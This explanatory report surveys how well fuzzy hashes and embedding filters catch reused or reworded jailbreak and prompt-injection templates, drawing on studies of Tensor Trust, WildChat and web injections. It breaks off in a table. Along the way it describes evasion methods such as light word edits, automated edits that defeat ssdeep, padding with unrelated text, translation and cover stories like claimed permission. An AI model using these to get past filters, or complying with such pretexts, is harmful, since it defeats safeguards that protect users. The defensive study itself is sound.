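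In a four-bit example with three words of equal weight, suppose "boil" hashes to 1010, "egg" to 1100 and "long" to 0011. The totals are +1, −1, +1 and −1, so the code is 1010. If an editor replaces "long" with "soft", which hashes to 0110, the totals become +1, +1, +1 and −3, and the code becomes 1110, a change of one bit. In a longer text each word contributes a smaller part of the totals, so a single replacement usually changes few bits or none.

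Manku and colleagues tested the method on 8 billion web pages at Google. They sampled pairs whose codes differed by one to ten bits and judged by hand whether the pages were near-duplicates. When pairs differing by at most three bits counted as matches, about three quarters of the matches were correct, and the method found about three quarters of the near-duplicates in the sample. The share it would find among all near-duplicates is probably lower, because the sample excluded pairs more than ten bits apart.

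A three-bit limit would be very strict for jailbreaks, because it corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.99. If all words are different and have equal weight, an attacker who replaces a tenth of a template's words lowers the cosine similarity to 0.9 and changes about nine of the 64 bits. The chance that three or fewer bits change is about 1%. Replacing a fifth of the words changes about 13 bits, and replacing half changes about 21, while texts with no words in common differ by about 32.

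Google needed a low limit because it had 8 billion stored codes, any of which could match by chance. A filter with 13,811 stored attacks could allow ten differing bits, and would then catch about two thirds of copies with a tenth of their words replaced. If codes were random, only about one harmless prompt in 7,000 would match a stored attack. The true rate would be higher, because harmless prompts and jailbreaks share common words, and Manku and colleagues found that SimHash codes bunch together more than random ones.

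### Fuzzy hashes: ssdeep and TLSH

Security analysts use fuzzy hashes to find altered copies of malicious files. These hashes work on raw bytes, so the same program can handle software, web pages and text. According to *ssdeeper* (2022), byte-level methods are usually faster than methods that compare how files appear to people, which must first interpret the file format.

Forensics Wiki's *Context triggered piecewise hashing* traces the method behind ssdeep, the best-known fuzzy hash, to SpamSum, a spam detector written by Andrew Tridgell. Kornblum (2006) adapted the method for forensic work, to find modified versions of known files even after someone has inserted or deleted data.

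*SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) outlines how ssdeep works. ssdeep divides a file into pieces at points determined by the content, computes a short code for each piece, and joins the codes into one string. To compare two files, it counts the insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighbouring characters needed to turn one string into the other, and converts the count into a score from 0 to 100. Because the content determines the cuts, an added sentence changes the pieces near it but not the later ones, which is an advantage over cutting at fixed intervals, such as every thousand bytes. But a small edit in every piece can destroy the match.

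TLSH, described by Oliver, Cheng and Chen (2013) in *TLSH*, slides a five-byte window along the file. At each position, it takes six combinations of three bytes and assigns each to one of 128 counters. The fingerprint records which quartile each counter falls in, along with some information about the file's length. Moving a paragraph barely affects the counts, so TLSH tolerates reordering. According to the project's page, Trend Micro's *TLSH*, the file must be at least 50 bytes long, which rules out only the very shortest prompts.

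Neither TLSH nor ssdeep measures how alike two pictures look. In *Using Randomization to Attack Similarity Digests*, Oliver, Forman and Cheng collected 911 images that spammers had altered to avoid detection, and converted them to uncompressed files before hashing. In the largest group, 389 versions of one stock-market advertisement, TLSH matched 1.2% of the images and ssdeep matched 0.6%.

### Tests on edited text

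In a 2013 test, TLSH's designers also compared it with ssdeep and with sdhash, which looks for statistically unusual 64-byte sequences. They used 79 texts, 14 altered versions of each, and some malware. The alterations were light: replacing one word throughout, changing the line width, doing both, or shuffling the lines. The table shows how often each hash matched two related files and two unrelated ones.

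| Fuzzy hash | Rule for a match | Related pairs matched | Unrelated pairs matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ssdeep | Similarity above 0 | 31.2% | 0.10% |
| ssdeep | Similarity above 50 | 27.3% | 0.004% |
| sdhash | Similarity above 0 | 37.1% | 0.05% |
| TLSH | Distance below 30 | 32.2% | 0.002% |
| TLSH | Distance below 50 | 65.3% | 0.52% |
| TLSH | Distance below 100 | 94.5% | 6.43% |

At strict settings, TLSH is only a little better than ssdeep. Its main advantage is that the user can loosen the threshold. Loosening ssdeep's threshold helps less, because ssdeep gives most related pairs a score of 0, the same as unrelated files. Nine of each text's 14 versions had new line breaks or shuffled lines, which probably explains many of ssdeep's misses. A jailbreak filter would probably do better if it removed line breaks before hashing.

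The loose settings become less practical with a large reference set, because the false-match rates apply to each comparison. Suppose a harmless prompt is as likely to match a stored attack as these unrelated files were to match each other, and that the comparisons are independent. With 1,000 stored attacks, TLSH would then flag more than 99% of harmless prompts at a threshold of 50. At a threshold of 30 it would flag about 2%, although that estimate rests on a single false match in 55,822 comparisons. TLSH also missed two thirds of the related pairs at a threshold of 30.

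In their later study, Oliver and colleagues had a program make random edits to 500 text and web files, keeping the changes that most reduced each file's similarity to the original. The program stopped when the hash no longer matched or after 500 rounds. For files under 10,000 bytes, which would include most prompts, it always defeated ssdeep, in seven rounds on average, and sdhash, in about 15. It defeated TLSH for only 21% of the files, and those took 84 rounds on average. If the researchers used their recommended threshold of 100, as they did for the images, part of this resistance comes from a setting that matched 6% of unrelated files in the earlier test.

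This attack requires computing the hash after every edit, which anyone can do with open-source software. An attacker who could only submit prompts and see whether the filter blocked them would have much less information. But the average of seven rounds suggests that ssdeep could fail even against an attacker who edits without any feedback.

A more recent test used YARA rules, which are short texts that describe the signs of a particular piece of malware. Analysts copy and edit these rules and share them on the code-hosting site GitHub. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen (2026), in *Mining the YARA Ecosystem*, wanted to know how many of 8.4 million published rules were distinct. To check whether ssdeep could help them find out, they made two kinds of altered copy from a set of original rules. In the first, they changed names, descriptions and minor details, so ssdeep should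 match the copy with its original. In the second, they mixed in parts of unrelated rules, so the copy looked similar but detected something else, and ssdeep should reject it.

The best threshold was a score of 65, which gave an F1 score of 0.77. F1 combines the share of variants that the hash finds with the share of its matches that are correct. If the two shares were equal, ssdeep would miss 23% of the variants, and 23% of its matches would be wrong. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues call this robust and effective, and it was good enough for their purpose of estimating how much duplication there was. The same F1 score would be poor for a filter that blocks people's prompts, although they made the test deliberately hard. The mixed rules resemble harmless prompts that borrow several sentences from a known jailbreak, which should be rare in ordinary traffic.

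## How much real attack text is copied or lightly edited?

A text fingerprint can catch exact copies and light edits of a known attack, so its value depends on where attackers get their text. A modest reference set could stop many attacks if most attackers paste a template already in circulation, but very few if each attacker writes a new prompt.

### Copying in the Tensor Trust game

The most detailed evidence comes from Tensor Trust, an online game that researchers released in 2023 to study prompt injection. Each player guards a virtual bank account with instructions to a language model and tries to break into other accounts by submitting text. An attack succeeds if the model replies with exactly "access granted". The game shows players the full text of every attack on their account, so anyone who loses money can copy the attack that worked.

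In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024, including players' tests against their own defences. The records contained 271,378 distinct texts, ignoring capitals and extra spaces, so the average text appeared about twice. They used MinHash to sort the texts into families by the Jaccard similarity of their five-character shingles. A text joined a family if its similarity to the family's first member was at least 0.6, and otherwise started a new one. This gave 121,226 families, the largest with 1,667 texts. A threshold of 0.5 would have given 98,695 families, and 0.8 would have given 163,976.

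A research assistant then compared 160 pairs of texts without knowing how the team had chosen them, and labelled every pair as edited copies. Of the 130 pairs from within a family, 98% used the same technique. The other 30 pairs were in different families at a threshold of 0.6 but in the same family at 0.5, and 73% of them used the same technique. The 0.6 threshold therefore puts some edited copies in separate families, so the family count understates how much editing went on. The sample included no pairs that were in different families at 0.5, so it can't show how many edited copies lie below that threshold. Because the assistant labelled every pair the same way, the sample also can't show whether they would have rejected an unrelated pair.

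Chen and colleagues measured copying directly by tracking what players did with the attacks they received. Players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten their defence, sending the same text to someone else within a week. For comparison, the researchers took up to five attacks that other players had sent to similar accounts in the previous day but that the player had never received. Players used 0.03% of those texts, so coincidence can explain very little of the copying. Players also copied selectively, reusing 0.72% of the attacks that had failed against them.

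The 10.0% figure leaves out edited copies, since it allows only for differences in capitals and spacing. It also includes players who attacked nobody that week and so could not have copied anything. In a broader count, owners returned to the game within a week of 27% of break-ins, and in 45% of those cases they used the same attack or an edited copy against another player.

Most of the copying came from players who were already attacking often. Among players who had made at least 50 attacks in the preceding week, the chance of reuse was 17.4 percentage points higher for a successful attack than for a failed one, compared with 0.4 points higher among players who had made none. 81% of the reuse in the two weeks after a successful attack happened on the first day. A matcher that took a day to add a new attack to its reference set would miss most of the copies made by that attack's first victims.

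The table below shows where each attacker's text came from. It covers 300,092 attacks of at least 40 characters, of which 18,817 made the model grant access directly.

| Origin of the text | Share of attacks | Share of successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker had received the same text | 8.9% | 23.2% | 16.4% |
| The attacker had received another text from the same family | 10.7% | 14.8% | 8.7% |
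| Others had used the same text, but the attacker had received nothing like it | 5.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| The attacker was the first to use the text | 74.5% | 48.1% | 4.1% |

Three quarters of the attacks used text that was new to the game when the attacker first submitted it, but most of those attacks failed. The other three rows cover 25.5% of attacks and 51.8% of successes. A matcher with a complete and up-to-date reference set could in principle have recognised most of those successful attacks. It could also have recognised some of the "new" text, because when a player kept editing their own failed attack, every version counted as new.

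Attackers have a reason to edit what they copy. After a break-in, many players changed their defences, and the text that had beaten them then worked less often. Its success rate fell by 47.4 percentage points more against those players than against everyone else. When Chen and colleagues included edited copies with a similarity of at least 0.8, the extra drop was 37.8 points, and it shrank to 24.5 points at a threshold of 0.6 and 16.5 points at 0.5. The margins of error for neighbouring estimates overlap, but the trend suggests that the changed defences gave less protection against more heavily edited copies.

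Tensor Trust differs from jailbreaking in ways that could raise or lower these numbers. Its attacks are prompt injections against 2023 models, and its players were competing for virtual money. The game gave each victim a copy of the attack, whereas chatbot users don't see each other's prompts. Every player also had the same goal, access to an account, so nobody needed to put a new payload into an old template. On the other hand, jailbreakers can find tested templates on public forums, while Tensor Trust's players could read only the attacks used against them.

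### Jailbreaks that people shared in 2023 and 2024

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 1,405 jailbreaks dating from December 2022 to December 2023, mostly from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. They compared every pair by edit distance, the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. They linked two prompts if the resulting similarity score was above 0.5, then used a program that looks for closely linked groups, or communities, and found 131.

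More than 90% of the communities had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small communities involved two user accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. So a few jailbreaks kept spreading and changing for months, while most soon disappeared. The people posting them were mainly amateurs, with 632 of the 803 accounts sharing a jailbreak only once, but one Discord user refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days.

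These figures describe the prompts people posted, not how often they were used. A prompt counts once in the collection whether one person or ten thousand pasted it into a chatbot. Edit distance can also miss some reuse that shingles would find, because it compares texts in order and counts a long paragraph that has been moved as deleted and retyped.

The average jailbreak in the study was 555 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). That length is encouraging for text fingerprints, because swapping a short payload leaves most of the shingles intact.

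Shen and colleagues also tested light editing against a November 2023 version of ChatGPT, which seemed to have a new safeguard against known jailbreaks. The most effective prompts succeeded 47.7% of the time unedited. Changing 1% of their words raised this to 51.7%, changing 5% to 77.8%, and changing 10% to 85.7%. A text fingerprint might have caught more of the edited prompts than that safeguard did, since it has a fair chance of matching a copy with a tenth of its words replaced.

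The best early source on jailbreaks in actual use is *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). The researchers offered the public free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models and, with users' consent, published about a million of the conversations. Many of the jailbreaks were exact copies of prompts circulating online. The researchers counted how often seven prominent prompts appeared between April 2023 and May 2024.

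| Jailbreak, by number of uses | Uses | Users | Uses that drew a toxic answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,903 | 211 | 61.8% |
| Second ("Do Anything Now") | 2,337 | 531 | 15.8% |
| Third | 1,684 | 294 | 68.3% |
| Fourth | 883 | 88 | 65.9% |
| Fifth | 408 | 56 | 60.8% |
| Sixth | 356 | 72 | 38.4% |
| Seventh | 274 | 45 | 71.2% |

Together these seven prompts account for 9,845 uses, so even a tiny reference set could have caught thousands of attempts. The most-used prompt appeared about 18 times per user, so a few persistent people can produce much of the traffic. The user counts are approximate because Zhao and colleagues identified users by their internet addresses. "Do Anything Now" had the most users and the lowest success rate. Unlike Tensor Trust's players, these users often copied a prompt that didn't work, and blocking those copies would have prevented little harm. The researchers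 picked the seven prompts for their prominence, so the counts don't show what share of all jailbreaks were copies.

A reference set drawn from public posts would also miss templates that people keep to themselves. *JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that groups similar conversations and compares them with 666 publicly reported jailbreaks. One analyst used it to examine 399 GPT-4 conversations that a moderation filter had flagged, and noticed a group of 28 conversations, of which 25 contained a harmful answer. Many of the prompts in this group began similarly, but the one the analyst examined closely shared no long passage with the reported jailbreaks. Another analyst found a similar case in WildChat, in which users opened with the same greeting and sometimes pasted the whole prompt again after the model refused.

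Some of this secrecy is deliberate. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking others not to post certain prompts publicly, to avoid detection. One community of jailbreaks took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. A chatbot's operator doesn't have to wait for prompts to spread like this, because it can look for repeated text in its own traffic.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examines whether jailbreaks were becoming more elaborate. The study measured features such as vocabulary, readability and how far a program could compress the text in a sample of 103,981 conversations, drawn from more than two million. Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary chats. The complexity of users' messages stayed about the same over time in WildChat, the one large source with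 dates spread over a long period.

That is what one would expect whether people kept pasting the same templates or kept writing new prompts of the same sort. The labels are also a problem, because Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if software rated the user's messages as toxic. A plain insult could therefore count, while a politely worded template might not. For both reasons, the study is weak evidence about reuse.

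### Repeated injections on web pages

Web pages sometimes contain hidden instructions for the AI systems that read them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected machines, and confirmed 15,387 such injections. Grouping texts whose words overlapped by more than 75% produced only 363 templates. Of these, 54 accounted for 95% of the injections, and 144 appeared only once.

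This looks like far more reuse than in Tensor Trust, but the method favours familiar wording. Khodayari and colleagues found their candidates by searching for 3,963 known phrases and variants, so they would have missed an injection in unfamiliar words. (The search also illustrates the trouble with keyword filters, since about half of its 31,206 matches were false alarms, such as tutorials about prompt injection.)

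They also counted every appearance of a text, so a site owner could add thousands to the count by putting the same line on thousands of pages. Four of the ten most widespread templates each came from a single host. Another appeared on 1,018 hosts, which is better evidence that a text has spread. Many of the injections weren't attacks in the usual sense. About 4,000 tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted material.

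### Reuse hidden by paraphrase

All these counts of reuse rely on finding similar text, so they miss known templates that have been completely rewritten. Chen and colleagues' method would put the Marta prompt and its paraphrase in separate families, so the paraphrase would count as new text. Some of the 74.5% of Tensor Trust attacks that used new text may therefore have been old attacks in new words. Khodayari and colleagues had the same problem when sorting injections by purpose, and switched from word overlap to embeddings because prompts with the same aim could have very different wording.

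This bias matters little for judging text fingerprints, which would miss the same paraphrases. But embeddings may be able to detect much more reuse than these counts suggest.

Counting similar texts may also overstate copying, because two people can write similar short texts independently. Chen and colleagues point out that similar wording doesn't prove that one text came from the other. This doesn't matter for a filter, since it would block both.

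### Templates and cover stories in 2026

Tensor Trust's players and the early jailbreakers had good reason to copy attacks, because writing a new one by hand takes work. A language model can now rewrite a template in seconds, but the evidence on whether attackers use models this way is indirect and mixed.

Skilled attackers still produce reusable templates. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them by experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Each could be applied to a new request by filling in a template, without a language model to write new text, though the 19 that used ciphers also needed an encoding step. However, templates are the most convenient jailbreaks to use in an experiment, so this selection may not be typical. FAR.AI's use of publicly posted building blocks is some further evidence of reuse.

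Google has seen some direct copying. Computer Weekly reported a "handful" of cases in which attackers tried publicly known jailbreaks on Google's Gemini models, including one hacking group that pasted in public prompts. Google later described an underground market for jailbreaking that sells services such as Xanthorox. If such a service puts every customer's request into the same hidden template, the company running the underlying model would receive prompts that differ only in the request. These payload swaps are the easiest variants to match.

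Other attackers rely on a cover story. Google's summary mentions some who approached Gemini with the persona of a cybersecurity expert. According to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*, an Iranian group posed as university students working on final projects or academic papers. Anyone can write a new story like these in a sentence or two, so two attackers with the same strategy may share almost no wording.

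Case studies from AI companies can't show how common each approach is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, but it classified them by hacking technique, which doesn't show whether any two accounts used the same prompt.

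*Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes prompt logs that the security group Cisco Talos collected from machines on which attackers had run AI coding tools. The logs contained no sophisticated tricks or encoding. Most of the time, the attacker simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied. These attackers were careless enough to leave logs behind, so more careful ones may work differently. But where a bare claim of permission is enough, similarity matching helps little, however often attackers repeat the claim, because it may be only one short sentence that an honest security tester could also write.

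## Do embeddings recognise a template in new words?

A text embedding is like an image embedding, except that its numbers represent what a text means. Two texts can have similar embeddings without sharing any wording, so a filter that compares embeddings might match the Marta prompt with its paraphrase even though a text fingerprint can't.

### How a model learns to embed text

An embedding model learns from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a sentence and its translation. Training adjusts the model so that the two texts in a pair get similar lists of numbers and texts from different pairs get dissimilar ones. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, use a standard formula for this kind of training, which researchers call contrastive:

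loss = −log [ e^(s⁺/T) / (e^(s⁺/T) + Σ e^(s⁻/T)) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity of two texts that belong together, each s⁻ is the similarity of two that don't, and T is a constant that controls how much small differences in similarity matter. With T at 0.1, a matching pair at 0.8 and one wrong pair at 0.6 give a loss of 0.13. If training lowers the wrong pair's similarity to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.002.

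A model trained this way has usually processed "head cook" and "chief cook" in similar contexts, so swapping one for the other should barely change the embedding, even though it can remove several shingles from a text fingerprint.

An embedding model learns what counts as similar from its training pairs. Galinkin and Sablotny (2025), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, note that some models learn to place a question close to its answer instead of close to similar questions. General-purpose embedding models also don't learn to identify jailbreaks. The Marta paraphrase should be close to the original because both are about a ship's cook, but a harmless story about one might be close too. The radio play uses the original's trick in a different setting, so its embedding could be further from the original than the harmless story's.

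### The nearest-neighbour rule

*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes how to build a filter from embeddings. The defender stores the embeddings of known attacks in a database. The filter embeds each new prompt with the same model and flags it if s(x) ≥ τ, where s(x) is the prompt's highest cosine similarity to any stored attack and τ is the threshold. If a prompt scores 0.58, 0.71 and 0.44 against three stored attacks, s(x) is 0.71, so the filter would flag it at a threshold of 0.68 but not at 0.75.

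Adding a new attack takes one more database entry and no retraining. Comparing a prompt with all 13,811 stored attacks, at 1,024 numbers per embedding, takes about 14 million multiplications, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

The same similarity threshold won't work for every embedding model. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) compared random pairs of online comments and found an average similarity of 0.111 with one model, 0.520 with another and 0.924 with a third. A score of 0.7 would be a close match for the first model but well below the average for random pairs for the third.

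Similarity scores can also rise with length. When the study compared the same comments at different lengths, the average similarity under BGE, a widely used family of embedding models, rose from 0.452 to 0.612. Many jailbreaks are long, so a threshold tuned on short harmless prompts could cause false alarms on long ones.

### Why one embedding blends template and payload

An embedding model computes a list of numbers for each word or part of a word in its context, then combines these lists, often by averaging, into one list for the whole text, called its embedding. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats a text's embedding as a weighted average of its sentences' embeddings. A jailbreak's embedding therefore lies somewhere between that of its template and that of its payload.

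Suppose a share w of each prompt is template and the rest is payload, and that the templates and payloads are all unrelated, with similarities of 0. Two prompts with the same template and different payloads then have

similarity = w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

The table also shows the opposite case, in which two prompts put the same payload into unrelated templates.

| Share of the prompt that is template | Same template, new payload | Same payload, new template |
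|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 76% (the Marta prompt) | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Real scores are less extreme, because unrelated texts usually score above 0. But a long template should still match when it carries a different request. With a short template, the embedding mostly reflects the request, so a harmless question on the same subject may be more similar to the stored attack than the same template with a different request is.

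The payload may also have more influence than its length suggests. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) found that the words of the template influenced the decisions of a detector trained on averaged embeddings less than the words of the harmful request did. Such a detector may be recognising harmful subjects more than reused templates.

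Gao and colleagues prove a more general result. If a text's embedding is the plain average of its k sentence embeddings, then

average similarity between the text and its sentences = √(1 − D(k − 1)/k)

where D is 1 minus the average similarity between two of the sentences. For ten sentences that have an average similarity of 0.8 to each other, the result is 0.91. For ten that have an average similarity of 0.2, it is 0.53, so the embedding of a varied text is a poor guide to any one part of it.

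They also tested real embedding models by lengthening sentences and then searching for the originals. When they repeated each sentence, the search almost always found the original. When they mixed in other sentences, the success rate fell to about 70%, and it fell further as they added more. An attacker could exploit this by surrounding a known jailbreak with unrelated text.

One remedy is to compare parts of the prompt separately. *Lost in a Single Vector* (2026) describes the same problem in document search, where a document may rank poorly even though a short passage in it answers the question. Its solution combines evidence from separate chunks. A jailbreak filter could likewise embed each passage of a prompt, much as containment is used to find a stored template inside a longer text. However, each extra passage adds another chance of a false match.

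Another remedy is to keep templates and payloads separate. Pingua, Murmu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating adversarial manipulation in LLMs*, stored 666 jailbreak prompts in one database and 390 harmful questions in another. Their filter caught 188 of 190 harmful questions and wrongly flagged 3 of 50 harmless ones. But the test questions came from the same source as the stored ones, so the filter may have been matching exact copies. The test also covered only questions, not reworded templates. Their embedding model ignores everything after the first 384 tokens, about 280 words. The jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555 tokens, so a payload at the end of one that long would not affect the match. A template that came after 280 words of harmless text would not affect it either.

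Farzam and colleagues trained a small add-on to a language model to separate a prompt's goal from its presentation. They built pairs of prompts that share a goal but present it differently, and pairs that share a presentation but have different goals. From these, the add-on learns to produce one list of numbers for the goal and another for the presentation. A detector that looks for unusual presentations then outperformed existing methods on several families of models. However, it needs the language model's internal signals, which companies that sell access to closed models don't usually provide.

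### Attacks translated from English

*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* is a demanding test of whether embeddings depend on wording. The researchers translated attacks into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, then looked for them using a reference set entirely in English. Translation changes nearly every word, so the text fingerprints of an attack and its translation would have almost nothing in common.

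The researchers' main embedding model was BGE-M3, which Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *M3-Embedding* for multilingual search. BGE-M3 can represent a text as several lists of numbers, but the researchers used a single list of 1,024 numbers, so template and payload blend as described above.

The table shows the detection rate on four public datasets at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The researchers took the reference set from one part of the first dataset and tested on a different part.

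| Dataset | English attacks caught | Translated attacks caught | Threshold for English |
|---|---|---|---|
| prompt-injection-safety (source of the reference set) | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% | 0.79 |
| safe-guard-prompt-injection (mostly standard templates) | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% | 0.68 |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% | 0.81 |
| Aegis 2.0 (many kinds of unsafe prompt) | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% | 0.81 |

The safe-guard results are the best evidence here that embeddings can recognise a template in new words. The filter caught most attacks even when every stored example was in another language. It did better on output from Google Translate (82.3–87.7%) than on output from M2M100 (78.5–82.9%), a small open translation model, so clumsier translation seems to lose some of the resemblance. Two other embedding models gave broadly similar results on this dataset.

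A paraphrase could still be harder to catch than a translation. A translator keeps the order of the sentences and nearly all the details, while someone rewriting a template can change both. Training also prepares a multilingual embedding model for translations in particular. The 91.9% for English may include attacks that appear in both datasets, since the researchers don't report how much the two overlap.

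The exact figures are also uncertain. An appendix gives a detection rate of 98.7% at a false-alarm rate of at most 0.4% for the same English attacks, which is inconsistent with the detection rate of 91.9% at a 1% false-alarm rate.

The 25.6% is surprising, because attacks from the dataset that supplied the reference set should be the easiest to match. They were probably close to the stored attacks, but so were the dataset's harmless prompts. At a threshold of 0.725, the filter caught 78.0% of the attacks but also flagged 28.4% of the harmless prompts. Wrong labels may be part of the problem. The researchers had two guard models check each attack before storing it, partly to reduce labelling errors, but didn't clean the test prompts the same way.

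JailbreakBench is difficult for a different reason. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) points out that many of its harmless prompts closely resemble harmful ones, such as a request for an email that asks a user for login details. A similarity filter has trouble telling the two apart because their subjects are alike.

The 3.3% result on Aegis shows that a collection of known attacks is a poor filter for harmful requests in general. It is weak evidence about reworded templates, because Aegis covers a wide range of unsafe content, much of which doesn't follow a standard jailbreak template.

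The thresholds in the table are also a practical problem, because the researchers picked a separate one for each dataset and language, and an operator usually doesn't know which kind of prompt is coming. A threshold of 0.68 worked well on safe-guard, but it would have flagged at least 28.4% of the harmless English prompts in prompt-injection-safety, since the stricter 0.725 flagged that many.

### The 96.2% fall in successful attacks

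*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* also reports that the filter cut successful attacks from prompt-injection-safety by an average of 96.2%. This is hard to reconcile with the filter catching only 20–26% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Both could be true only if the filter caught nearly all the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

The paper doesn't give the threshold behind the 96.2%, but its other numbers show that it was much looser. For each test, the paper lists how many attacks succeeded with the filter in place, and what share this was of the attacks that got through. Dividing the first number by the second gives the number that got through:

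attacks that passed = successful attacks / success rate among attacks that passed

Of the 500 attacks translated into Russian with M2M100 and sent to the model Qwen3-4B, 5 / 0.625 = 8 passed the filter. Across the sets of translated attacks where this can be calculated, between 4 and 14 passed, so the filter blocked 97–99%.

Blocking that many attacks would also have blocked many harmless prompts. In another experiment on the same dataset, the filter caught 91% of the attacks that Google had translated into Russian, but it also flagged 55% of the harmless prompts. Catching 99% would require an even lower threshold. The 96.2% figure therefore doesn't show how well the filter performs at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

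On safe-guard, the filter blocked more than half of the attacks on average but cut successful attacks by only 50.0%. Of 500 attacks translated into Russian with M2M100, it blocked about 358, but successes against Qwen3-4B fell only from 94 to 44. About 31% of the attacks it missed succeeded, while 14% of those it blocked would have succeeded without the filter. This is the reverse of the pattern in Piet and colleagues' monitor, which mostly missed attacks that didn't work. The attacks the filter missed may have succeeded more often because a model's safety training covers the best-known attacks, which leaves it more vulnerable to those that look least like them.

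### Larger reference sets

Adding attacks to the reference set can raise a prompt's highest similarity but never lower it. If the threshold stays the same, the filter catches more attacks, but each stored attack is also another chance for a harmless prompt to match. The codebook researchers measured this on random subsets of their reference set. The table shows their results for English prompts, with the false-alarm rate in brackets.

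| Part of the reference set | safe-guard | prompt-injection-safety | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 82.4% (0.7%) | 94.8% (63.2%) | 16.9% (5.5%) |
| 50% | 89.1% (1.2%) | 96.4% (71.0%) | 21.6% (8.2%) |
| 75% | 90.8% (1.1%) | 97.1% (73.7%) | 23.3% (9.0%) |
| 100% | 94.0% (1.8%) | 98.1% (80.1%) | 28.8% (11.8%) |

On safe-guard, quadrupling the set raised detection by 11.6 points and false alarms by 1.1 points, which may be worthwhile. On prompt-injection-safety, it raised detection by only 3.3 points and false alarms by 16.9 points. An operator should therefore test a larger set on harmless prompts like those its users send, and raise the threshold if necessary.

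A small reference set can catch many attacks when they share templates. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores each prompt by its similarity to the three closest stored jailbreaks. If the prompt doesn't match closely enough, an AI agent compares it with summaries of known attack strategies. A second agent checks the model's answer, and when it catches an attack that the first agent missed, the system can add that prompt to the reference set. Starting with nothing stored, the system raised its detection rate from 3.3% to 80.0% after an average of about 90 attack prompts.

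With its databases filled in advance, GuardrailAgent caught every attack that used either of two well-known fixed templates. It caught 70–77% of attacks from PAIR, a method in which a language model keeps revising the prompt until it works. These rates can't be attributed to similarity matching alone, because they include the comparison with known strategies and the check on the answer.

### Classifiers trained on embeddings

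The nearest-neighbour rule doesn't learn which features of an embedding matter. A trained classifier can give more weight to the features that best separate attacks from harmless prompts.

In a study first released in December 2024, Galinkin and Sablotny compared nearest-neighbour matching with a trained neural network. They used 1,580 jailbreaks and 15,505 other prompts, keeping a fifth of the data for testing. Unlike the codebook filter, their nearest-neighbour method stored harmless prompts as well as jailbreaks and gave each new prompt the label of its closest match. Using embeddings from Nvidia's NV-Embed model, it caught 88.0% of jailbreaks with a false-alarm rate of 3.1%. The neural network, trained on the same embeddings, caught 86.9% with a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. Training helped slightly, raising the F1 score from 0.793 to 0.824.

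Their best classifier overall was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It used embeddings from a different model, and its results varied widely between outside datasets. It had an F1 score of 0.960 on JailbreakHub, where it missed 4.4% of jailbreaks, but 0.283 on ToxicChat, a collection of chatbot prompts with relatively few jailbreaks, where it missed 81.3%.

The JailbreakHub result is probably inflated. Most of the training data came from Shen and colleagues' collection, as did JailbreakHub, so the classifier had probably seen many of the test prompts before. ToxicChat is a better test of unfamiliar attacks, although results also depend on the embedding model and how strict the classifier is. A random forest with another embedding model missed only 29.7% of ToxicChat's jailbreaks, but its false-alarm rate was 4.6% instead of 0.2%. Galinkin and Sablotny did not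 run the nearest-neighbour method on either dataset, so their study doesn't show whether it would have done better.

The more recent *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) tests whether a filter can work without storing thousands of attacks. Qiu and Li first retrained an embedding model to place harmful prompts close together and far from harmless ones. They then grouped the harmful and harmless prompts separately into 4 to 12 clusters each and stored only the centre of each cluster, which they call a prototype. The filter classes a new prompt as harmful if it is sufficiently closer to a harmful prototype than to a harmless one.

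They compared this with a simple classifier on the same embeddings, and with three versions of that classifier that also received "structural" features. These features describe where a prompt lies relative to the clusters, not how its text is laid out, so the study doesn't test the kind of structure that an email filter might look at.

| Method | Accuracy on WildGuardMix | Accuracy on WildJailbreak | Accuracy on BeaverTails |
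|---|---|---|---|
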